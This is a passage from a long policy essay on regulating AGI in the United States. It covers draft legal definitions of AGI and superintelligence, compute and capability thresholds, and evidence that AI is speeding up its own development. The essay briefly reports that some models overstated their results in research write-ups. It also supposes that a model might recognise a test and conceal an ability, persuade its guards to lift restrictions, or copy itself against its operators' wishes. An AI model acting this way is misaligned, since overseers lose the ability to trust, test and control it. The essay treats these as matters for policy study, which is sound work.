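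But a law can set a general duty instead of a numerical threshold. Since 1938, American companies have had to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it. Congress has amended that law many times, but officials have applied its basic duty to antibiotics, vaccines and gene therapies without needing a new statute each time. The EU's AI Act similarly compares each model with the most advanced ones available, and the European Commission can change the compute threshold itself. Kupor's argument is therefore a strong objection to writing a particular test into a statute, but a weak one to a general duty that an expert agency keeps up to date.

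David Sacks shares Emil Michael's worry about slower development and weaker competition. In an August 2025 post on X, he wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI, in which one model would improve itself and leave the others behind, had proved wrong. The leading models were instead converging in performance, which he thought might be the best outcome. On this view, competition already stops any one company from becoming too powerful, and rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow would weaken that protection.

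The harm from a delay depends on its length. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor put Chinese companies at most six to twelve months behind American ones. If the gap is still about that size, a government review of up to 30 days would use up a modest part of the lead, while the open-ended Sanders-Casar pause could use up all of it. Concern about speed is a good reason to oppose the pause, but it does little to justify opposing incident reports or a short review.

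This worry also conflicts with the argument about slow change. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a lead of a few months matters little in a competition that will last decades. If they are right, a short delay would do the United States very little harm. An official who thinks a few months could decide the outcome has to believe that AI is quite unlike electricity. It is hard to hold both views, though either can support opposition to AGI rules.

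### The systems already in use

Some critics of Section 1535 think the Pentagon should concentrate on the AI it has. Improve the News' *NDAA Bill Proposes Pentagon AI Futures Committee for AGI Preparedness* (2025) summarises their view that AGI is a "dangerous distraction" while China puts existing AI to practical use. Radha Plumb, who ran the Pentagon's AI office until January 2025, and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, made a related argument in *Foreign Affairs* in April 2025, saying that winning the AI race means deploying the best technology as well as developing it.

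These critics mainly want the armed forces to use more AI, sooner. The complaint about testing is narrower, and serving officers do not seem to have made it prominently in public, but some evidence supports it. The Pentagon's AI office was already short of staff for its work on responsible AI early this year, and Harrigan's amendment would also have it prepare for AGI. Defining tiers of AGI would take specialists' time away from checking targeting software that a brigade will use next year.

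The testing itself is difficult. Kapoor, Narayanan and others have proposed measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). Suppose two programs each identify 95 of 100 vehicles correctly, but one makes its mistakes at random and the other only in snow. They are equally accurate, yet a commander can plan around the second program's weakness. In a joint text of 2025, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team expected AI to remain unsuitable for settings that demand very high reliability until at least 2029. Choosing targets is surely one of those settings, and American commanders already use AI software such as Maven.

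It is less clear that AGI draws resources away from this work. Section 1535 came with no budget. The largest recent cut to military testing came in May 2025, seven months before Section 1535 became law, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office by about half. He justified the cut as a way to remove duplication and save money, and dropping AGI from the law would not restore those posts.

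Work on current AI models and preparation for AGI also overlap. A good method for checking whether an operator can override a system would be useful for current models and essential for later ones. The two efforts compete mainly for a small number of specialists, and Congress could ease that competition by paying for more of them or by having the Pentagon finish assessing current models first.

### If AI matched experts in every field

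All these arguments are easier to make while AI remains much better at some tasks than at others. In the blog post *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) claims that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can acquire the full range of human abilities, including managing other AI systems. If it could, it might also do much of the work that has slowed past technologies, such as redesigning factories and training staff.

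That would shorten the delays but not remove them. Clinical trials and building power stations would still take time, and voters and trade unions could still object. The argument about slow economic change would still hold in a weaker form, but the argument about security would mostly fail, because neither an attacker nor a system acting on its own needs many people to cooperate.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. They make two testable predictions, that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events and that it will not do much better at persuading people to act against their own interests. If the prediction about persuasion fails, their confidence in human control will be much harder to justify, because a persuasive enough system could convince the people guarding it to lift its restrictions.

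If a system matched experts in every field, it would meet nearly every definition of AGI, and the objection to the term would be much weaker. But by then it would be late to start writing rules. While lawmakers could still prepare, they would be dealing with systems that were good at some tasks and poor at others, so naming particular abilities would still be good advice.

Faster progress would make fixed thresholds go out of date even sooner, which strengthens Kupor's point about how to write a law. It would also make having no law more harmful. The Pentagon would no longer have to choose between preparing for AGI and testing current systems, because the general system would be the one in use.

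### Whether waiting for proof leaves time to act

People who want early rules reply that lawmaking takes too long to wait until the danger is obvious. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. If AI took over AI research while a law was still being made, serious harm might follow clear evidence much sooner than that. Thompson adds that AI's dangers can surprise even its developers, and he thinks this justifies letting governments keep some products off the market.

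Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk might be zero, and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers thought had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. Astronomers could measure the asteroid without bringing it closer, but some of the evidence about AI may come only from building the more powerful systems that people are worried about.

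Their warning about hasty government action is more persuasive. They think an intervention needs a stronger justification if it restricts people because of harm that has not happened, burdens companies for what others might do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. In the 1990s the American government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Keeping the restrictions would have made the internet less safe.

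But by the same standard, a law that Congress debates in advance is less extraordinary than an emergency order after an incident. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 showed that this choice is real. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that governments that neglect resilience may have to take harsher measures later.

They also want early warning of self-improving AI and a government ready to change course. An early warning is useful only if someone has the authority to respond to it. Congress could grant that authority now but have it take effect only if particular evidence appeared, so it wouldn't apply to today's models. A president might stretch such a power to cover ordinary software, or companies might dispute the evidence until it was too late to act. The seriousness of those risks would depend largely on how precisely Congress could describe the evidence.

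## Can AGI be defined in law?

Congress could write a law whose strictest powers take effect only when certain evidence appears, but the law would have to describe that evidence more precisely than "AGI has arrived." Lawmakers have written definitions of AGI that are good enough for ordering a study of it, but none is precise enough for a court to fairly send someone to prison based on it.

### What a legal definition has to do

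A company that reads a law should be able to tell whether the law covers its system. Lawyers call this notice, and the US Constitution requires it. Courts can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so vague that prosecutors can choose their targets. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had disagreed for years about which crimes met that description.

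The Court is more lenient about vague rules for businesses, especially when the penalty is a fine, because a company can take legal advice or ask the regulator what a rule means. A law that only orders officials to study something punishes nobody, so Congress can word it as loosely as it likes.

A definition also has to be testable, so that two competent examiners reach the same answer about the same system. It has to be hard to evade too, and precise wording often fails at this. American law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". Bump stocks let a rifle slide back and forth with its recoil, so that the trigger keeps hitting the shooter's finger. A rifle with one can fire nearly as fast as a machine gun, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that bump stocks fell outside the definition. Congress used broader wording for designer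 drugs in 1986, when it extended its controls to chemicals "substantially similar" to the drugs it had already listed. That wording is harder to evade, but it leaves honest chemists less sure of what is legal.

Advances in technology can also make a definition outdated. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop computer by boasting that the American government classed it as a weapon. The computer's speed exceeded an export limit that officials had set with supercomputers in mind.

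### The wording Congress has considered

Members of Congress have been trying to define AGI since at least December 2017, when a bipartisan group led by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have created an advisory committee on AI in the Commerce Department but did not pass. The table compares it with four later texts.

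| Text | Term | Meaning | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUTURE Act, 2017 | AGI | A "notional future" system that seems at least as intelligent as a person in its cognitive, emotional and social behaviour | Advice from a committee |
| S. 2604, July 2025 | AGI | A system that could match or exceed human intelligence on most cognitive tasks | A study and a Pentagon strategy |
| Hawley-Blumenthal, September 2025 | Superintelligence | A system that works alone for long periods, matches people in most domains or tasks, and might change itself so as to escape control | Plans for preventing or managing it |
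| Section 1535, December 2025 | AGI | None | A study and a Pentagon strategy |
| Sanders-Casar, September 2026 | Superintelligence | AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity | A ban, with up to 20 years in prison |

The 2017 definition would cause problems in court because it describes AGI as a "notional future" system, which excludes any system that already exists, however capable it is. The emotional and social requirements are also odd for security purposes, since a machine could plan a war without meeting them. But it is sensible to judge a system by its apparent behaviour, because a court can examine behaviour but cannot settle whether a machine truly understands anything.

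#### The definition that Congress dropped

S. 2604, Senator Rounds's bill, has the tidiest definition of AGI, but nearly every phrase in it would be hard to apply in a criminal case. It covers systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". A model might have that potential only after another year of training, or only when connected to better software. Applying "most" requires a count of cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed list, and no agreed way to decide whether writing a sonnet and writing a limerick are one task or two. "Human intelligence" could mean that of an average adult or of a Nobel laureate.

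The bill also distinguishes AGI from narrow systems "designed for specific tasks in defined domains". A developer could therefore argue that it designed its model only for programming, even if customers were using it to plan military campaigns. These details would have mattered little in the bill itself, which only set up a committee.

Congress took the committee from an earlier bill but dropped that bill's definition of AGI. The enacted text, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), mentions AGI four times without defining it, and for "artificial intelligence" it refers to the five-part definition in the fiscal 2019 NDAA. Congress had based that definition largely on the FUTURE Act, but had also left out the FUTURE Act's definition of AGI.

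Defining the committee's subject as systems "more advanced than any existing" ones was reasonable for a study, because the definition never goes out of date as the technology advances. The same phrase would be useless for deciding when a law applies, because a developer would have to compare its unfinished model with every other model in the world, including secret ones.

#### Two definitions of superintelligence

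The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence as a system that has all three of the following abilities, or could easily be modified to have them. It must operate on its own for long periods in open-ended settings, perform at least as well as people in most domains or tasks, and have the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly defeat human control. Including easily modified systems would stop a developer from escaping the definition by switching off one feature before an inspection. President Biden's 2023 order used a similar provision.

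The requirement to match people in most domains is almost the same as Rounds's definition of AGI. A system could therefore be AGI under one senator's bill and close to superintelligence under another's, although Roll Call notes that people generally use "superintelligence" for something beyond AGI. "Could plausibly" is also vague enough to cause long legal disputes. But the compulsory tests and the fines of at least $1 million a day depend on a compute threshold. The senators used the vague definition only for planning, where it does little harm.

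The Sanders-Casar bill attaches its heaviest penalty to some of its loosest terms. The phrase "exceeds human cognition across domains", from Roll Call's description of the bill, could mean outperforming the best person in every field or an average person in several. Nobody can safely test whether a system is capable of destroying humanity, so a jury would have to choose between expert predictions.

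The bill's list of "precursor characteristics" is more concrete but very broad. The ability to deceive people would cover a poker program that bluffs, and the ability to modify its own functions might cover a coding assistant that edits its own settings file. Whether a model can "uplift" weapons design depends on what the user could have done without it. The proposed AI department could narrow all three terms in its rules, and would need to do so before anyone risked prison. Congress could also limit the penalty to people who knew that their system had the forbidden abilities. Courts often treat such a knowledge requirement as a partial remedy for vagueness.

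### The order that renamed AI

President Trump made the vocabulary more confusing on 29 September 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows.

Trump had tried out the name at the United Nations a week earlier, saying that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order mentions no other consultation. According to Stanciuc, the White House also argued in its *Fact Sheet*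 (2026) that the name "artificial intelligence" implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. The computer scientist John McCarthy used that name in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College.

#### An old definition under a new name

The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which Congress enacted in January 2021 as part of the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter. That definition covers a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" to meet objectives that people have set. A spam filter fits this definition because it decides which messages to hide, so the order's term "Super Intelligence" also covers spam filters.

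Because the definition refers to "human-defined objectives", someone could argue that it excludes a system that has developed its own aims, which is what people fear most from superintelligence. A court would probably reject that argument, because people would still have set the objectives used in training. But a law on loss of control should not use this definition unchanged.

Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term. Dickey says in *AI by any other name?* that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies, which refer to the same systems in some settings but not in every legal setting. The law firm Wiley adds in an alert, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, that federal language may diverge from the terms in state laws and international industry standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary AI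 standards, has already said it is updating its communications.

The Pentagon's report under Section 1535 is an official report, so it should use "Super Intelligence" for AI, but the statute requires it to discuss "artificial general intelligence". The order's published summaries do not explain how to handle that phrase. A reader could easily mistake a chapter on "advanced Super Intelligence" for one about machines far beyond human ability.

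#### The definition due in November

The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislation defining Super Intelligence. He also had to recommend any further executive action and consider whether the new definition should replace the existing one for AI. As of early December, there was no readily visible public record that he had submitted the proposal. The White House may have received it without publishing it, since published accounts of the order describe a duty to submit the text but not to release it.

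Wiley expects the proposal to follow the themes of Kratsios's 23 September speech to the UN Security Council, in which he promoted economic growth and argued against new international bodies that could constrain innovation. Those themes offer few clues about the proposal's wording. Kratsios could attach the new name to the old definition, which would require a lot of editing but change the law little. If he instead reserved "Super Intelligence" for very capable systems, Congress would be considering a legal category close to AGI, with the same problems as Rounds's definition.

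A change to the 2021 definition would also affect any law that refers to it. It would not automatically affect Section 1535, which uses the 2019 act's definition of AI. Federal law could then define AI one way for the Pentagon's committee and another way, under a different name, for civilian research programmes.

### Comparing AI with people

Almost every definition of AGI compares a machine with people, so a law would have to specify which people, how much time they have and what tools they can use. A model might beat a junior lawyer working from memory but lose to a partner with a library and a week to work. These people also use AI now, and a definition that let them use it would become harder to meet with every new model.

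The required success rate also matters. METR, which collected the definitions of AGI described earlier, times how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, then finds the length of task that a model can finish at a given success rate. In its 2025 study, the tasks a model could complete 80% of the time were about a fifth as long as those it could complete half the time. If a law required a machine to do "a day's work", whether a machine qualified would therefore depend on how often it was allowed to fail.

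A regulator could specify a legal test for AGI in detail. It might choose 200 tasks, pay 50 professionals to attempt each one, and require a model to beat the median professional on at least 150 of them. That test would be usable, but the important decisions would be which tasks to include. A developer could also train its model to do badly on those tasks, or a rival could train one to do very well on them and badly at everything else.

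### Economic value and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition doesn't need a list of tasks, because a task's economic value determines whether it counts and how much.

Automation changes what counts as most of the economy's valuable work. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms, and machines now do most of that work better than people can. Machines have already passed the charter's test by the standards of that economy. But people moved to other jobs, and the work that machines took over became a small part of total spending. If the definition is tied to the current economy, this could keep happening, and AI could take over one occupation after another without ever officially doing "most" valuable work.

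OpenAI and Microsoft discovered how hard it is to use AGI as a legal trigger. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI's board could end some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that the company had achieved AGI, so Microsoft had a strong reason to want a more objective standard.

The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI financially, as a system capable of earning about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's early investors. An accountant can count profits, but a system's capability to earn them has to be forecast. Profits also depend on prices, competitors and interest rates, so a highly capable system that OpenAI gave away would fail the test. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they gave up on the idea and relied on a fixed date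 in 2032.

The two companies had excellent lawyers, detailed knowledge of the technology and billions of dollars at stake. They tried using one side's judgement as the trigger, then money, then expert opinion, and finally chose a date. A date works well as a legal trigger in most respects because it is clear to everyone and nobody can evade it, but it doesn't measure what the technology can do. Congress could use a date to make itself review a law, but not to decide when a system had become dangerous.

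### Levels and batteries of tests

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing a single threshold for AGI with a scale. Their levels compare a system's performance with that of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They graded autonomy separately, because people may choose to use a very capable system only as an adviser.

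A scale suits lawmakers because they can increase the duties at each level instead of imposing them all at once. Representative Harrigan's proposal for Pentagon tiers of AGI takes a similar approach. But Morris and colleagues did not supply the tests needed to place a system on their scale, and they expected that set of tests to need constant additions. AI's abilities are also very uneven, so a model that is a Virtuoso at mathematics but hardly better than a beginner at managing a long project has no obvious level.

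Dan Hendrycks and colleagues supplied tests in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they base their tests on a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. The theory gives them ten areas, each worth 10% of the total:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
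- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them accurately
- vision
- hearing
- speed

GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from experience as people do. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two strongest public models of late 2026, does not appear to have a published score.

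The breakdown of a model's score is more informative than the total. A law with a threshold of 90% would treat a model with full marks in nine areas and none in the tenth the same as a model with 90% in every area. If the missing ability is long-term memory, the first model may struggle to carry out a plan lasting months, while the second could do almost anything a capable adult can.

Weighting the ten abilities equally also has little connection to security. Hearing counts for as much as reasoning, although a system that cannot process sound could still design a pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure progress towards human-like intelligence, and their tests are useful for that. A legislature would need to know which of the abilities make a system dangerous, and would probably regulate those.

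### Why compute thresholds lose their meaning

A law that uses a compute threshold does not have to define intelligence. Developers plan large training runs months ahead and know roughly how many operations each will take, so they know before they begin whether the law will apply, which is clearer notice than any other definition gives. However, compute is only a proxy for ability, and it becomes a less accurate one every year as training methods improve.

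If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, after three years. A law that still had a threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover a model with the same abilities it was meant to regulate, even if the developer had used 20 times the minimum computation.

The best-known estimate of the rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, which examined models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, slightly slower than a threefold fall each year, with a wide plausible range of five to 14 months. The table applies these rates to an ability that initially takes 10²⁶ operations.

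| Time for the requirement to halve | Operations needed after one year | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 months | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.8 × 10²³ |

Even the slowest of these rates would make the threshold six times too high within three years, and the fastest nearly 150 times too high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, compared models across many tests and found somewhat faster progress than earlier work. Other researchers think much of the gain appears only in very large models, so small developers may benefit less. Threefold a year is still a reasonable working figure, but Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the computation needed for hacking or biology may have fallen at a different rate.

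As the largest companies use more and more computation to train their models, a legal threshold based on training computation that once covered a single experimental model soon covers many ordinary products. It also misses smaller models with dangerous abilities.

Developers can also reduce a model's counted training compute without giving up much ability. They can train a small model on a large one's answers, or run a model for longer on each query, which adds nothing to the training total. They can divide training into stages and count only the first. California's 2025 law on frontier models counts the later stages too, but a company that builds on another developer's model may not know the total.

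Congress could let an agency revise the threshold, as Biden's order did. But an agency that divided a threshold of 10²⁶ by three each year would reach about 4 × 10²³ after five years, and would then have the same problem with ordinary businesses and universities as a treaty limit. Compute is therefore a good way to decide whose models officials should examine, but a bad way to decide which models are too dangerous to release.

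### Testing for a particular ability

Capability thresholds measure the danger more directly than definitions of AGI do. Biden's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" could have applied to a model that was excellent at hacking but poor at most other things, which no definition of AGI would cover.

But the same definition also added a minimum size to its capability test, requiring a model to have "at least tens of billions of parameters", the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. A smaller model that could help someone make a nerve agent would have been exempt, and better training methods have made small models much more capable since 2023. The drafters probably wanted to spare small developers, but the minimum made the definition go out of date faster.

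Testing how much a model helps with weapons is difficult because the result depends on what the model is compared with. Researchers can randomly divide novices into two groups, give one group the model, and compare how far each gets with a similar but harmless task. The model may look very dangerous if the other group has only a search engine, but only slightly better if that group can use last year's models. A regulator that updated the comparison every year could therefore approve ten small improvements without noticing how large the total had become.

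Developers also need to know which models will qualify. The June 2026 order uses a secret hacking test, which would normally be a serious failure to give them notice. The order partly makes up for this by letting a company ask whether a model in development is likely to qualify. heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* points out that a developer might otherwise underestimate its model and accidentally break its voluntary commitment. Such advance rulings would be even more useful in a binding law.

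Tests are better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-defended network during an examination, the examiners know that it can. If it doesn't, it may still be able to, because the examiners may have used the wrong instructions or too little computing time, or the model may have recognised the test. A law should therefore let officials examine a model again after its release.

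### One model under every definition

GPT-6.2 Astra shows how widely the definitions differ. The model came out in November 2026 and was the first to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. When the test appeared in March, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%.

GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that it scored 70.3% with the standard setup. A law covering any model that scored at least 90% would therefore apply to GPT-6.2 Astra only if the adapted setup were used.

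Both scores can be defended. A standard setup lets examiners compare models on equal terms, while an adapted one shows more of what a model can do, and people who want to misuse a model will also adapt their software to it. For safety purposes the higher score is the better guide, so a law should require examiners to look for the best setup. But a model could then suddenly become illegal because someone unconnected to its developer had written better software for it.

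Other definitions differ by much more than 30 points. Most of the verdicts below are judgement calls, because many of the definitions have no official test.

| Definition | Does GPT-6.2 Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Official meaning of Super Intelligence | Yes, like a spam filter |
| FUTURE Act: AGI | No, if only a "notional future" system can qualify |
| S. 2604: AGI | Arguably yes, because "potential" and "most" are easy to satisfy |
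| Section 1535: AGI | No definition to apply |
| Hawley-Blumenthal: superintelligence | Disputable, mainly over self-modification and escape from control |
| Sanders-Casar: superintelligence | Probably not, if it must exceed people in every domain |
| Sanders-Casar: precursor characteristics | Probably yes, on a strict reading of "deceive" |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not, since much valuable work is physical |
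| $100 billion in profits | Not shown, and OpenAI was still making losses in the third quarter |
| Morris and colleagues' levels | "Competent" or higher on many tasks, with no agreed overall level |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' tests | Not shown, and doubtful unless it can store lasting memories |
| More than 10²⁵ operations | Almost certainly |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | Probably, though OpenAI does not appear to have published the figure |
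| June 2026 hacking test | Any result is secret |

Better measurements would settle only a few of these disagreements. OpenAI could publish the number of operations, and Hendrycks and colleagues could run their tests. But experiments cannot establish whether "most cognitive tasks" includes physical work, or whether the right comparison is with an average adult or an expert. Those choices depend on the purpose of the law, and a court that had to make them would be writing the law.

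Courts often interpret vague terms, so a supporter of the term "AGI" could argue that they can interpret this one too. Judges decide whether a driver was "reasonable" or a merger harms competition, and they have developed detailed answers over many cases. That works because such disputes are common and usually involve harm that a court can remedy afterwards. There may be very few cases about AGI, and the first could come too late for courts to build up precedent slowly. The comparison suggests that an expert agency would do better than a jury, because it can issue guidance before anything goes wrong.

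### Matching the wording to the penalty

Congress can still regulate very powerful AI despite these problems, but they suggest that it should use different triggers for different duties. The term "AGI" is good enough for a law requiring a study or a contingency plan. A duty to tell the government about a large training run can depend on compute, because a company covered by mistake would only have to do some paperwork. A duty to submit to tests can depend on compute plus an agency's power to name smaller models it finds worrying, which is much like the EU's current approach.

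Emergency powers need more care. Congress could let an agency restrict a system after finding that it has an ability named in the law, such as doing most AI research without people, or copying itself to other computers and staying there against its operators' wishes. Helen Toner's suggestion that people name the event that matters is useful here. Researchers still have no agreed measure of automated AI research, but they can give a system a fixed research problem and compare its results with a human team's, which they cannot do for AGI as a whole.

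Congress could avoid defining AGI in criminal law by making it a crime, punishable by prison, to knowingly defy an agency's order to stop or change work on a system. The agency would first examine the system and give the developer written reasons, and the developer could quickly appeal the order to a court. Developers would have clear notice, and no jury would have to decide whether a machine was smarter than humanity. The AI Kill Switch Act works partly in this way, since its largest fine is for defying an order to shut down a system.

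This approach would fail if officials never found out about the system. A duty to report large training runs would cover most of the leading companies, and Congress could make it a crime to lie in those reports, a familiar offence that needs no definition of intelligence. The reporting duty would not cover a small team that reached the same abilities with far less computation, and falling training costs would make such teams more common. Officials would have to find them through intelligence work, tips from employees or cloud computing records, as they do now with people who try to make other dangerous things in secret.

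## Would AGI give one country a sudden and lasting advantage?

How urgent any of these laws is depends partly on what AGI would do for the country that got it first. Supporters of a race think it would bring a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on rivals before they catch up. That claim has four links:

1. AI speeds up its own development.
2. The leading country pulls further ahead of its rivals.
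3. Its lead in AI becomes a lead in military power.
4. Rivals cannot copy the technology, or sabotage it, in time.

There is now fairly good evidence that AI speeds up its own development. The evidence for the rest of the chain is thinner, and some of it points the other way. This matters more for some policies than for others:

| Policy | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Race to build AGI first | All four links |
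| Deter rivals by threatening sabotage (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) | A lead in AI could become decisive, but rivals can still sabotage it |
| Ban or license superintelligence | People might lose control of it, whoever builds it |
| Plan for emergencies, such as RAND's five problems | Some of the links might hold |
| Make no separate rules for AGI | Change is slow enough for existing institutions to handle |

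A race is the most demanding policy to justify because every step in the argument for it must hold. Someone can support a ban while believing that AGI would give no country an advantage, although rapid self-improvement would make the ban more urgent.

### Does AI speed up its own development?

Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of three figures that would let the public follow progress inside the laboratories. Anthropic had its own models rate the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. Soni (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research but was not fully autonomous in any part of it.

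The same article gives the share in March as 1%. The trend is probably more reliable than the level, because a rating model that scores too high would inflate every month's figure. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such numbers.

A 26% share does not show how much faster research has become. If AI did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Even if AI instantly did 90% of the work, research would go at most ten times as fast. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has already run into it, because people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

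OpenAI measures effort instead. Its research organisation logs 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In June the agents' total was still below the human total. Effort is an even weaker guide to the speed of research, since an agent can spend a day on a useless experiment.

#### METR's estimate of a doubling

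The best evidence on the speed of AI progress comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They examined test scores for released and unreleased models, staffing and computing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

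METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI's help accounts for about 80% of it, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The size of the acceleration is much less certain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the researchers analyse the tests, and the figure falls to 1.4 times when they include models from other companies.

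Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. This commercial concern is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

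#### One doubling or many

Doubling the speed of progress would be a big change, but a decisive advantage would probably require progress that keeps accelerating, which happens only if each improvement takes less time than the last. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each improvement doubles the productivity of AI researchers. If each one requires 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each requires 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so the acceleration fades.

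Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, says a "naive extrapolation" puts full self-improvement less than a year away. It is naive partly because research also needs experiments, which run on a limited number of chips, and AI can design experiments faster than companies can build data centres to run them.

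#### Epoch's test of new ideas

Epoch AI tested a different part of research, the invention of new methods. It gave AI agents a problem that human researchers had recently solved with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the solution. They could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Epoch compared their best method with the human one.

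*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the technique, so their results are weak evidence of whether AI can invent one like it.

This was a demanding test, because Epoch chose a method that had worked well enough to publish, and most human attempts at a new method fail too. It also covered only one problem, and Anthropic's internal evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving. The Next Web reports that at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

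The two sets of results are compatible. AI can greatly speed up a laboratory's work by writing code and running experiments while people still supply most of the best ideas. The acceleration should then slow once those ideas become the limiting factor, unless AI learns to supply them too.

#### What would settle it

The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment inside an AI company in which two groups of researchers worked on similar problems with the same computing power, but only one had the latest AI. If that group's advantage grew with each new generation of models, progress would be compounding. A company might refuse to withhold its best tools from half its staff, so an easier option would be to repeat Epoch's test with dozens of unpublished methods and see whether models regularly match them.

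CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that without such tests, it may be difficult to detect an "intelligence explosion" or rule one out in advance. The public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that testing is also getting harder, even for specialists.

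### When might AGI arrive?

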